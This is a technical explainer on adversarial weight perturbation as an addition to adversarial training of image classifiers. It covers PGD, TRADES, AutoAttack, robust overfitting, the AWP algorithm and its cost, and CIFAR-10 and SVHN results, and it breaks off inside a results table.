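# Adversarial weight perturbation in adversarial training

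## What is adversarial training, and why does its robustness carry over poorly to new data?

Adversarial training teaches neural networks, chiefly image classifiers, to answer correctly even when an attacker has made small changes to the input. The network learns from altered copies of its training images, and an attack makes each copy as hard as it can for the network in its current state. Researchers regard the method as one of the strongest practical defences against such attacks, but much of the robustness a network gains on its training images doesn't carry over to new ones. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) introduced adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) as an addition to adversarial training to address this weakness. AWP shifts the network's weights, as well as its inputs, toward higher loss at each training step.

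### Adversarial examples

A classifier network turns the pixel values of an image into a score for each possible label. The scores also depend on the network's weights, which are the numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusts. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct label. The gradient of the loss is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and training repeatedly moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction.

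An attacker can use the same gradient on the input. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) kept a trained network's weights fixed and searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found a hard-to-see change for every image they tried. In one set of photographs, the network labeled every altered image "ostrich". They called such inputs adversarial examples. The term now usually means an input altered within a small fixed limit so that a model gets it wrong.

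The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Other networks, including some trained on a separate half of the data, also misclassified many of the same adversarial examples, so one unlucky training run cannot be the cause.

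Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with simple arithmetic. Suppose part of a network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, and the weights have average size $m$. Changing every input by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. Each change is tiny, but the total grows with the number of inputs, and even a 32 by 32 pixel image in three colours has 3,072 of them. They used the same reasoning to design an attack that needs little computation, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images cut the error of one type of MNIST network on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%.

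### The min-max objective and PGD

FGSM takes a single step, and a network can learn to resist that step and little else. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large limit had no robustness at all against attacks that take several steps. They started instead from a statement of what a robust network should achieve. For $n$ training images it reads:

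$$\min_{w} \rho(w), \qquad \rho(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x_i'), y_i\big)$$

Here $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$, $x_i$ is a training image with label $y_i$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The inner maximum replaces each image with the allowed alteration $x_i'$ that gives the highest loss, and the average of these losses over all images is the adversarial loss $\rho(w)$. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts the weights to reduce $\rho(w)$. The subscript $\infty$ means the limit applies to each pixel separately. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, which means no colour value may change by more than 8 on its scale from 0 to 255.

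Finding the inner maximum exactly is out of reach for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(f_w(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack starts from a random point within the limit. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and uses the projection $\Pi$ to return any pixel past the limit to it. FGSM takes a single step of length $\epsilon$ from the clean image. For CIFAR-10 training, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 on the 0–255 scale. After the attack, the training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the adversarial examples, updates the weights once, and makes new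 examples for the next batch.

The evidence that this procedure minimizes the adversarial loss is experimental. Danskin's theorem guarantees that the weight gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that reduces the adversarial loss, but only for smooth functions and exact maxima, and real networks meet neither condition. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, although the final points were far apart. A much worse alteration that gradient-based search would miss could still exist. In training, the adversarial loss fell steadily.

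Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images and 45.8% of test images attacked with PGD-20, the 20-step version of the attack. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made that trade-off explicit by splitting the robust error into the ordinary error on clean inputs and the boundary error. The robust error is the share of inputs on which an attack within the limit can succeed. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across.

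Their toy example shows how far accuracy on clean data and robustness can conflict. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into short segments of length $\epsilon$ with alternating labels. The perfect classifier makes no errors on clean points, but every point lies within $\epsilon$ of the other label, so an attacker always succeeds. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, but attacks can't increase its error rate.

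Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part of the error. In the notation that AWP papers use, its loss is:

$$\rho^{\mathrm{TRADES}}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big\{ \mathrm{CE}\big(f_w(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_w(x_i)\,\|\,f_w(x_i')\big) \Big\}$$

CE is cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, computed here on the clean image. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change under attack. The KL term doesn't use the label, so it penalizes any change in the prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct. The factor $\beta$ sets the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD-20 from 44.7% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7%.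 With a larger network and $\beta = 6$, Zhang and colleagues reached 56.6% under PGD-20, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' model under the same attack.

### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. An attack can miss adversarial examples, and a weak one misses many, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true robustness. For years, new defences had high reported robust accuracy that fell under stronger attacks.

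Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two reasons why PGD can fail. Its step size is fixed, and a bad choice weakens the attack. Also, when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

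AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when all the network's scores are multiplied by the same factor. FAB searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted label, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

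Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the gap exceeded ten points. Adversarially trained models held up comparatively well. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0%, and TRADES from 56.4% to 53.1%. These drops suggest that PGD overstates the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained model by about three points, though some defences in the test lost thirty points or more.

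### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, long training seldom does harm, and a network that fits its training set perfectly can still keep improving on new images, or at least stay level. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that this does not hold for adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with a Wide ResNet, a broad variant of the ResNet, for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). They used PGD with ten steps of size 2/255 as the attack in both training and testing. The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each update, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 100 and 150.

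The robust test error (100% minus robust accuracy) fell to 43.2% shortly after the first drop in the learning rate, then rose, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs. Meanwhile, the robust error on the training images kept falling. Clean test error also fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. Rice and colleagues named this pattern robust overfitting and found it on every data set they tried.

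| Data set | Limit per pixel | Best robust test error | Robust test error at the end | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

The ImageNet row deserves some caution. Rice and colleagues continued training models that others had released, and the error varied widely between epochs, with a standard deviation of almost nine points at the end. The other rows are steady to within half a point.

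Much of the paper looks for the cause of this overfitting, and it rules out several candidates. The learning-rate drop does not explain the overfitting, although on CIFAR-10 it begins there. Smoother schedules made the error curve smoother, but the error still rose by the end of training, and its best value was worse. On SVHN, where the learning rate started lower, overfitting began before any drop. Network size does not explain it either. Wider networks did better both at their best and at the end of training, but the gap between those two results remained.

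Standard remedies for overfitting did little on their own. On a PreAct ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 with its layers slightly reordered, penalties on large weights left the final robust error at 53% or above. Altering the training images worked better, with a final error of 48.8% for cutout, which blanks out patches, and 49.1% for mixup, which blends pairs of images.

Early stopping, the oldest remedy, worked best on its own. It means ending training early and keeping the checkpoint, or saved model, with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. Choosing a checkpoint by its test results leaks information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues also held out 1,000 training images and used those to choose the stopping point. The PreAct ResNet-18 chosen this way had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Only combining early stopping with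 added unlabelled images clearly beat early stopping alone, with a robust test error of 40.2%.

Much of the apparent algorithmic progress over several years came from differences in when training stopped. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached a robust error of 42.3% under the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used, slightly better than the 43.4% reported for TRADES. TRADES had also relied on early stopping. Its public code ended training one epoch after the first learning-rate drop, and when Rice and colleagues trained it for longer, its robust error rose to 50.6%. The two methods also perform about equally under AutoAttack, with a robust accuracy of 53.4% for the early-stopped PGD model and 53.1% for TRADES.

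### The robust generalization gap

The robust generalization gap is robust accuracy on the training data minus robust accuracy on the test data at a given point in training. It differs from robust overfitting, which is a fall in robust test accuracy as training continues. Wu and colleagues found that after 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a PreAct ResNet-18 classified about 84% of its training images correctly under attack but only 43% of the test images, a gap of 41 points. For ordinary training, they put the gap in accuracy on clean images below 10 points.

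Early stopping keeps the gap between training and test robust accuracy small, because the gap only widens after roughly epoch 100. But it does so partly by ending training before the network has fit the training data well. At that stage, robust accuracy on the training data was only about 60%, more than 20 points below what it later reached. A better remedy would let training continue and carry more of the gain over to new images.

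Researchers are still studying why the gap is so wide. One reason is the amount of data needed. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites theoretical work in which robust learning needs far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple models of the data. That makes a gap unsurprising, but it does not explain why test robustness gets worse with further training.

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, still treat robust overfitting as an open problem. Their network's robustness peaked at epoch 108 of 200, and the later decline was mild with a perturbation limit of 2/255 and severe with 8/255. They suggest that late in training a network stops using features that several classes share, because these also raise the score of a wrong class. Wheels, for example, help to distinguish a car from most other classes but also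 raise the score for trucks. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, instead attribute robust overfitting to the memorization of hard training examples. A survey passage in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists memorization and a sharp loss landscape as possible causes, and early stopping and weight averaging as partial remedies.

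### Loss surfaces and flat regions

In the loss landscape here, each horizontal position represents one setting of all the network's weights, and the height of the surface is the adversarial loss at that setting. Training moves the weights downhill on this surface. A real network has millions of horizontal directions instead of two, but slope and curvature mean the same thing.

This surface differs from the one that adversarial training works on directly. PGD holds the weights fixed and perturbs each image to raise the loss, and training on the perturbed images flattens the loss around each original image. The min-max objective above does not control how quickly the loss rises when the weights change.

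The width of the valley might matter because the training images are only a sample, so the loss surface they define approximates the surface for all images. Suppose the two surfaces have the same shape, but the valley for new images lies slightly to one side. A network at the bottom of the training valley would then have a much higher loss on new images if the valley is narrow, but hardly any higher if it is broad.

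In one dimension, the loss near a minimum is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}kw^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the minimum and $k$ is the curvature. If new data shifts the minimum by 0.1, the loss at the trained weights rises by 0.5 when $k = 100$ and by 0.005 when $k = 1$. With many weights, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) replaces $k$, and the loss rises steeply along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

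The argument assumes that the loss surfaces for training images and new images differ mainly by a shift. This may not hold, since the surface for new images could also be higher or have a different shape. Flatness also helps little where the loss is high. A network that gives every image the same scores may have a perfectly flat loss surface and still be useless, which is why Wu and colleagues expect a benefit only where robust accuracy on the training data is also high.

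Flatness is also hard to measure because the result can depend on how a network's weights are scaled. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and set negative ones to zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every output unchanged. But a weight shift of fixed length is now ten times smaller relative to the first layer's weights and ten times larger relative to the second's, so the same classifier can look flat or sharp. A useful measure of flatness therefore has to set the size of the shift relative to the size of the weights.

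## How does adversarial weight perturbation work, step by step?

AWP trains a network to minimize both its adversarial loss and how sharply that loss rises when the weights change slightly. At each update, the training program finds a small shift of the weights that raises the loss, computes the gradient at the shifted weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The shift is used only during training, so it doesn't slow the finished network.

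### From a flatness term to the worst nearby weights

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues start from two requirements. The adversarial loss $\rho(w)$ on the training data should be low, and it should rise little when the weights move. For a weight shift $v$, the rise is $\rho(w+v) - \rho(w)$. Adding the two quantities gives:

$$\rho(w) + \big(\rho(w+v) - \rho(w)\big) = \rho(w+v)$$

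The loss at the original weights cancels, so a network that minimizes the loss at shifted weights serves both requirements at once. It remains to choose $v$. Earlier methods drew it at random, but most random directions hardly change the loss of a large network. AWP uses the worst shift within a set $\mathcal{V}$ of small ones:

$$\min_{w} \max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \rho(w+v)$$

Here $\rho(w+v)$ is an average over all the training images. For each image, it takes the loss of the shifted network $f_{w+v}$ on the worst allowed alteration.

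Suppose one setting of the weights has an adversarial loss of 1.0 that rises by 0.3 under the worst shift, and another has a loss of 1.2 that rises by only 0.05. Ordinary adversarial training favors the first setting because its loss is lower before the shift, but AWP favors the second because its loss is lower after the shift (1.25 versus 1.3).

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* objected that training could shrink the flatness term simply by raising $\rho(w)$. This would not lower the objective, which is the sum of the two, because the increase in $\rho(w)$ would cancel the decrease in the flatness term. $\mathcal{V}$ also includes the zero shift, so the worst-case loss can never be lower than $\rho(w)$, and pushing it down limits both $\rho(w)$ and the flatness term. But the objective has no separate setting for how much flatness matters,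 so the size of the allowed shift has to control that.

### One alteration per image, one weight shift per batch

Altering an image changes the loss only on that image, so PGD can search for the worst alteration of each image separately. But all images pass through the same weights, and a weight shift that raises the loss on one image may lower it on another. AWP therefore looks for the single shift that most raises the average loss.

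An example with two images and one weight shows the difference between a shared shift and a separate shift for each image. Suppose raising the weight by 0.01 increases the loss on image A by 0.03 and decreases the loss on image B by 0.02, and lowering it by the same amount has the opposite effects. The shared shift that most increases the average loss is upward, and it adds 0.005. If each image could have its own shift, the weight would go up for A and down for B, and the average loss would rise by 0.025. No single network can have both weights, so the 0.025 increase cannot occur. The maximum over $v$ therefore has to stay outside the average in the formula.

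Wu and colleagues call the image alteration a "local" worst case and the weight shift a "global" one. They see the two as complementary, since an attack on single images doesn't account for what happens to many examples together. Computing the weight shift on the whole training set before every update would take far too long, so in practice the program computes the "global" shift from the average loss over the images in the current batch.

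### A separate limit for each layer

The input limit $\epsilon$ is a fixed number, the same for every pixel. A fixed number would not work for weights, because their typical size differs from layer to layer. AWP limits the shift in each layer $l$ to a fraction of that layer's weights:

$$\|v_l\| \le \gamma \, \|w_l\|$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of the sum of squares, and $\gamma$ is the perturbation size. Wu and colleagues mostly used $\gamma = 0.005$, which lets a layer whose weights have norm 20 shift by at most 0.1. They also tried the sum of absolute values as the norm, which made almost no difference to robust accuracy.

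The relative limit also deals with the scaling problem that makes flatness hard to measure. If one layer's weights in a ReLU network grow tenfold and the next layer's shrink tenfold, the allowed shifts grow and shrink with them. The limit therefore allows equivalent shifted networks before and after the rescaling, so the worst-case loss is the same.

### One training step

For each batch, training with AWP and the default settings proceeds as follows.

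1. Attack the images. PGD takes ten steps on each image, using the network's current weights. The weight shift $v$ is zero at this stage.
2. Shift the weights. The program computes the gradient $g_l$ of the average loss on the attacked images with respect to each layer's weights, and takes one step uphill:

$$v_l = \gamma \, \|w_l\| \, \frac{g_l}{\|g_l\|}$$

3. Compute the training gradient on the same attacked images, this time at the shifted weights $w+v$.
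4. Update the weights with learning rate $\eta$ and remove the shift:

$$w \leftarrow (w + v) - \eta \, \nabla \rho_{\text{batch}}(w+v) - v$$

Dividing by $\|g_l\|$ in step 2 keeps only the gradient's direction, so the shift always has the full length that the limit allows. The general algorithm can take several smaller weight steps and, like PGD, project the result back whenever it exceeds the limit. A single step of the default length lands exactly on the limit, so no projection is needed.

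Step 4 adds $v$ and then subtracts it, so the update equals $w - \eta \nabla\rho_{\text{batch}}(w+v)$, as a reviewer of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* pointed out. The longer form follows the steps of a program, which overwrites the weights in memory with shifted ones, updates them with the optimizer, and then undoes the shift.

Another reviewer worried that a network whose weights are always in their worst position might never learn the task. The small limit guards against this by keeping the network half a percent away from its real weights during training, and the shift is computed from scratch for each batch. A large enough $\gamma$ does make training difficult.

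The procedure only approximates the objective. PGD alters the images using the original weights, and the program does not repeat the attack after shifting the weights, so slightly more harmful alterations may exist for the shifted network. A single uphill step also may not find the worst weights. Wu and colleagues offer no guarantee for this part of the search; they relied on experiments and left the theory to later work.

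The paper also leaves some practical details open. It defines the limit for "the weights" of each layer but doesn't specify whether the shift extends to biases or to the scale factors in normalization layers, which keep the size of a network's internal signals steady. It also doesn't mention a warm-up, a number of epochs before weight perturbation begins, though later code has an option for one. *A2* (2022) describes a method that automatically searches for a good training attack, and its code builds on the AWP code. In the instructions for that code, *A2 efficient automated attacker for boosting adversarial training*, the command for training with AWP sets the warm-up to 0, so the weights shift from the first epoch. The commands for training without AWP set it to 200, so the shift never starts in a run of the usual 200 epochs.

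The code for *Geometry-aware Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, a later variant, uses different settings. Its example commands use a warm-up of 5 epochs for plain adversarial training and none for TRADES, with ten weight steps per batch instead of one. Two results labeled "AWP" may therefore come from somewhat different procedures.

### An example with one weight

This example applies the procedure to a model with a single weight. The model's score is $wx$, with $w = 2$ and $x = 1$, and the correct label is $+1$. The logistic loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-wx})$, which falls as the score rises. The input perturbation is limited to 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, much larger than in practice so that the effect is visible.

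The attacker moves the input from 1 to 0.5 to lower the score. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weight is now $-0.134$, so lowering the weight raises the loss. The largest allowed shift, $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, takes the weight to 1.8, where the gradient is $-0.145$.

| Stage | Input | Weight | Loss | Size of the weight gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
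| After the input attack | 0.5 | 2 | 0.313 | 0.134 |
| After the weight shift | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.341 | 0.145 |

The update starts from the original weight of 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, AWP moves it to 2.0145, while ordinary adversarial training would move it to 2.0134. AWP's step is about 7% larger because the loss is steeper at the shifted weight.

The approximations don't affect the result in this example, because an input of 0.5 is the worst alteration at either weight and a single weight can move in only two directions. In a network with millions of weights, the shift can change the update's direction as well as its length, and the direction matters more.

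### AWP as a penalty on the gradient

For a small shift, the loss changes approximately in a straight line, which gives another way to understand AWP. To first order,

$$\rho(w+v) \approx \rho(w) + \sum_l g_l \cdot v_l$$

where $g_l$ is the gradient of the adversarial loss in layer $l$. Each product $g_l \cdot v_l$ is largest when the shift points along the gradient and has the full allowed length $\gamma\|w_l\|$, which is the shift that step 2 produces. Putting it into the formula gives:

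$$\max_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \rho(w+v) \approx \rho(w) + \gamma \sum_l \|w_l\| \, \|g_l\|$$

So AWP behaves like adversarial training with an added penalty based on the product of each layer's gradient norm and weight norm. In the example, the penalty is $0.1 \times 2 \times 0.134 = 0.027$, and the loss rose by 0.028. The difference of 0.001 comes from curvature. Rescaling the layers doesn't affect the penalty, since multiplying a layer's weights by 10 divides its gradient by 10.

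Unlike this formula, the training step treats $v$ as a constant when computing the gradient, even though the limit $\gamma\|w_l\|$ grows with the weights. In the example, the exact worst-case loss is the loss at $0.9w$, and its derivative has size $0.9 \times 0.145 = 0.130$. That is smaller than the 0.134 of ordinary adversarial training, whereas AWP uses 0.145. The exact derivative includes a term that favors small weights, because smaller weights allow a smaller shift, and the AWP update omits that term. In effect, the update penalizes each layer's gradient norm, with the layer's current weight norm as a fixed multiplier.

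Wu and colleagues compared the weights of a PreAct ResNet-18 trained with and without AWP. The early layers looked alike, but the deeper layers of the AWP network had smaller weights, spread more evenly around zero. They did not establish what caused this difference.

The first-order picture also has a limit of its own. At an exact minimum the gradient is zero and the penalty vanishes, so the rise in loss depends on curvature alone:

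$$\rho(w+v) - \rho(w) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, v^{\top} H v$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian. Training rarely reaches such a point on every batch at once, because the gradients of single batches differ and the adversarial loss on the training data usually stays well above zero. The AWP update therefore depends mainly on how steep the loss is for the current batch. It also depends on curvature, because the gradient at $w+v$ differs from the gradient at $w$ by approximately $Hv$.

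### The TRADES version

AWP works with any form of adversarial training that has a loss to minimize. For TRADES, PGD looks for the alteration that changes the network's prediction most, as it does without AWP. It has to start slightly away from the clean image, because at the clean image the change in prediction is zero and so is its gradient. The program then takes the weight step uphill on the full TRADES loss:

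$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Big\{ \mathrm{CE}\big(f_{w+v}(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{w+v}(x_i) \,\|\, f_{w+v}(x_i')\big) \Big\}$$

The sum runs over the $m$ images in the batch, and the final update uses the gradient of the same loss. Both the cross-entropy term for the clean image and the other term use the shifted weights. The shift can therefore raise the loss by making the clean prediction worse or by making the prediction less stable under attack, and training has to make the network robust to both. In plain adversarial training, the weight shift is computed only from attacked images.

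Wu and colleagues also gave versions for MART and RST that follow the same pattern. MART is a form of adversarial training that puts more emphasis on images the network gets wrong. RST adds unlabelled images, labels them with an ordinary network's predictions, and then applies the TRADES loss.

### What the extra step costs

Nearly all the time in adversarial training goes into passes, each of which runs a batch forward through the network and a gradient backward. With ten-step PGD, ordinary adversarial training needs eleven passes per batch: ten for the attack and one for the weight update. AWP adds one more to compute the gradient in step 2, which should increase training time by about one eleventh, or 9%. Wu and colleagues reported an increase of about 8%.

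The reviewers of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* found that figure hard to believe. One thought the extra gradient should double the training time, and another thought AWP might take more than twice as long as plain adversarial training. The second reviewer still wanted a comparison of measured running times after the authors replied. The number of passes supports the lower figure, because AWP reuses the attacked images. The training time would double if PGD had to attack the images again after each weight shift, which the general algorithm allows but the default settings avoid.

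Timings in *A2* support estimating training time by counting passes. On a Wide ResNet with 34 layers, PGD took 19.75 seconds with one step, 147.09 with ten and 287.76 with twenty, or about 14 seconds for each additional step. Training with AWP took 920 seconds per epoch on the same architecture, but this cannot confirm the 8% without a matching time for training without AWP.

The relative increase in computation depends on how much the attack itself requires. With a one-step attack such as FGSM, ordinary adversarial training needs only two passes per batch, so a third adds 50%. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, treated this as a serious drawback, since speed is the reason for using a one-step attack.

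Lin and colleagues compute the input shift and the weight shift from the same backward pass, which can give the gradients for both, so the weight shift needs no extra pass. However, the weight gradient then comes from images that PGD or FGSM has not yet attacked, and the input attack does not account for the weight shift. They argue that a small weight shift changes the outputs only slightly, so an input attack made for the original weights will probably still work.

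Lin and colleagues studied catastrophic overfitting, a different problem from the one AWP addresses. It can occur in training with a one-step attack, when robust accuracy against PGD falls from its peak to almost zero within a few updates while the network still resists the one-step attack. In a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual one, they found that the early layers became distorted first and most. Removing the largest 10% of weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network cut its accuracy under FGSM by 22 points and raised its accuracy under PGD to only 2.65%, but doing the same to the last layers had less effect.

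For this reason their method shifts early layers more than late ones. For layer $l$ of $L$, the size of the shift is

$$\lambda_l = \lambda_1\left(1 - \left(\frac{\ln l}{\ln (L+1)}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the size for the first layer and $\kappa$ controls how quickly the sizes fall. In a network of 17 layers with $\kappa = 1$, the ninth layer gets 24% of the first layer's shift and the last layer gets 2%. The method also lets weight shifts accumulate, whereas AWP starts again from zero with every batch. Lin and colleagues reported that it prevented the collapse at 16/255.

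### How many steps are enough

Two settings could improve the general algorithm's search for the worst weights. One is the number of weight steps it takes on the same attacked images. The other is the number of rounds, each of which attacks the images again with the latest shifted weights and then extends the shift. Wu and colleagues varied each setting on a PreAct ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD, and measured robust accuracy under PGD-20. The pass counts below follow from the algorithm.

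| Procedure | Passes per batch | Extra passes | Effect on robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight shift | 11 | none | baseline for AWP |
| 1 weight step, 1 round (default) | 12 | 9% | 55.39% |
| 5 weight steps, 1 round | 16 | 45% | almost the same as the default |
| 10 weight steps, 1 round | 21 | 91% | almost the same as the default |
| 1 weight step, 2 rounds | 23 | 109% | little improvement |
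| 1 weight step, 3 rounds | 34 | 209% | little improvement |

Taking more steps does not make the shift longer, because the default step length is $\gamma$ divided by the total number of weight steps. Ten steps of a tenth of the length cover at most the same distance as one full step, so the extra steps can improve only the direction. Within a distance of half a percent of the weights' norm, the loss is apparently close enough to linear that the first gradient already points in the right direction.

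With a single round, the images are attacked at the original weights, but the loss is computed at the shifted ones. An extra round corrects this mismatch but helps very little, which suggests that the attacked images stay nearly as hard for the shifted network. The shortcut of Lin and colleagues relies on the same assumption. The evidence comes from one network and one data set, and the default result varied by about 0.4 points between runs, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. However, an extra round doubles the training time, so it would need to help a lot to be worthwhile.

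### How AWP differs from SAM

Foret and colleagues proposed sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in 2020, the same year as AWP, for ordinary training without attacks. SAM also shifts the weights toward higher loss before each update and removes the shift afterward, but it computes the loss on the original inputs:

$$\min_w \max_{\|v\| \le r} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i), y_i\big)$$

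AWP looks for flat regions of the adversarial loss, while SAM does the same for the clean loss. In the one-weight example, SAM with $r = 0.2$ would leave the input at 1 instead of moving it to the attacked value of 0.5, and would shift the weight to 1.8, where the gradient has size 0.142 instead of 0.119. Experiments are needed to tell whether SAM still makes a network more robust.

AWP and SAM also limit the shift differently. SAM in its original form has a single radius $r$ for all the weights together, so layers with large gradients take most of the shift. Suppose layer A has weights of norm 20 and a gradient of norm 0.1, while layer B has weights of norm 5 and a gradient of norm 0.3. With $\gamma = 0.005$, AWP shifts A by 0.1 and B by 0.025, which is 0.5% of each layer's weights. A SAM shift of the same total length would move A by 0.033 and B by 0.098, which is 0.2% of A's weights and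 2% of B's. The SAM shift raises the loss more for the same total distance, but rescaling the layers would change its percentages and leave AWP's the same.

The extra pass increases computation proportionally more for SAM than for AWP. SAM raises the number of passes per batch from one to two, which doubles the computation of ordinary training. Adversarial training with ten-step PGD already needs eleven passes, and AWP adds one more.

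## How much robustness does it add on standard image benchmarks?

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at the last epoch is about ten percentage points higher for a network trained with AWP than for one trained without it. Early stopping alone would recover most of that difference. AWP usually adds one to three points over a network trained with early stopping.

### The original results

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with plain adversarial training (AT) and with AT plus AWP, and measured robust accuracy under PGD-20. They repeated each run five times, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy never exceeded 0.4 points.

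The experiments limit the attacker in two ways. The per-pixel limit is the usual 8/255. The $L_2$ limit applies to the whole image and caps the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes at 128/255, or about 0.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. An attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ length of about 1.7, so the $L_2$ limit allows much less change overall, and robust accuracy under it is higher.

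| Data set | Limit | AT, best | AT, last | AT with AWP, best | AT with AWP, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | per pixel | 53.36% | 44.49% | 59.12% | 55.87% |
| CIFAR-10 | per pixel | 52.79% | 44.44% | 55.39% | 54.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | per pixel | 27.22% | 20.82% | 30.71% | 30.28% |
| SVHN | $L_2$ | 66.87% | 65.03% | 72.57% | 67.73% |
| CIFAR-10 | $L_2$ | 69.15% | 65.93% | 72.69% | 72.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | $L_2$ | 41.33% | 35.27% | 45.60% | 44.66% |

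AWP is ahead in all twelve comparisons. The "best" columns slightly overstate both methods' robustness, because Wu and colleagues chose those checkpoints by their test results. The paper also gives inconsistent values for the perturbation size $\gamma$ behind the CIFAR-10 figures, with 0.01 in the main text and 0.005 in an appendix that reports the same per-pixel results.

### What early stopping would have given anyway

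At the last checkpoint on CIFAR-10, under the per-pixel limit, AWP is 10.29 points ahead. But plain AT had lost 8.35 points since its own best checkpoint, and anyone who kept that checkpoint would have those points back without AWP. The rest of the arithmetic is:

$$\underbrace{10.29}_{\text{gain at the last checkpoint}} = \underbrace{8.35}_{\text{early stopping alone}} + \underbrace{2.60}_{\text{gain at the best checkpoint}} - \underbrace{0.66}_{\text{AWP's own decline}}$$

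The same split for all six settings, in points, looks like this:

| Data set | Limit | Gain at last | Early stopping alone | Gain at best | AWP's own decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | per pixel | 11.38 | 8.87 | 5.76 | 3.25 |
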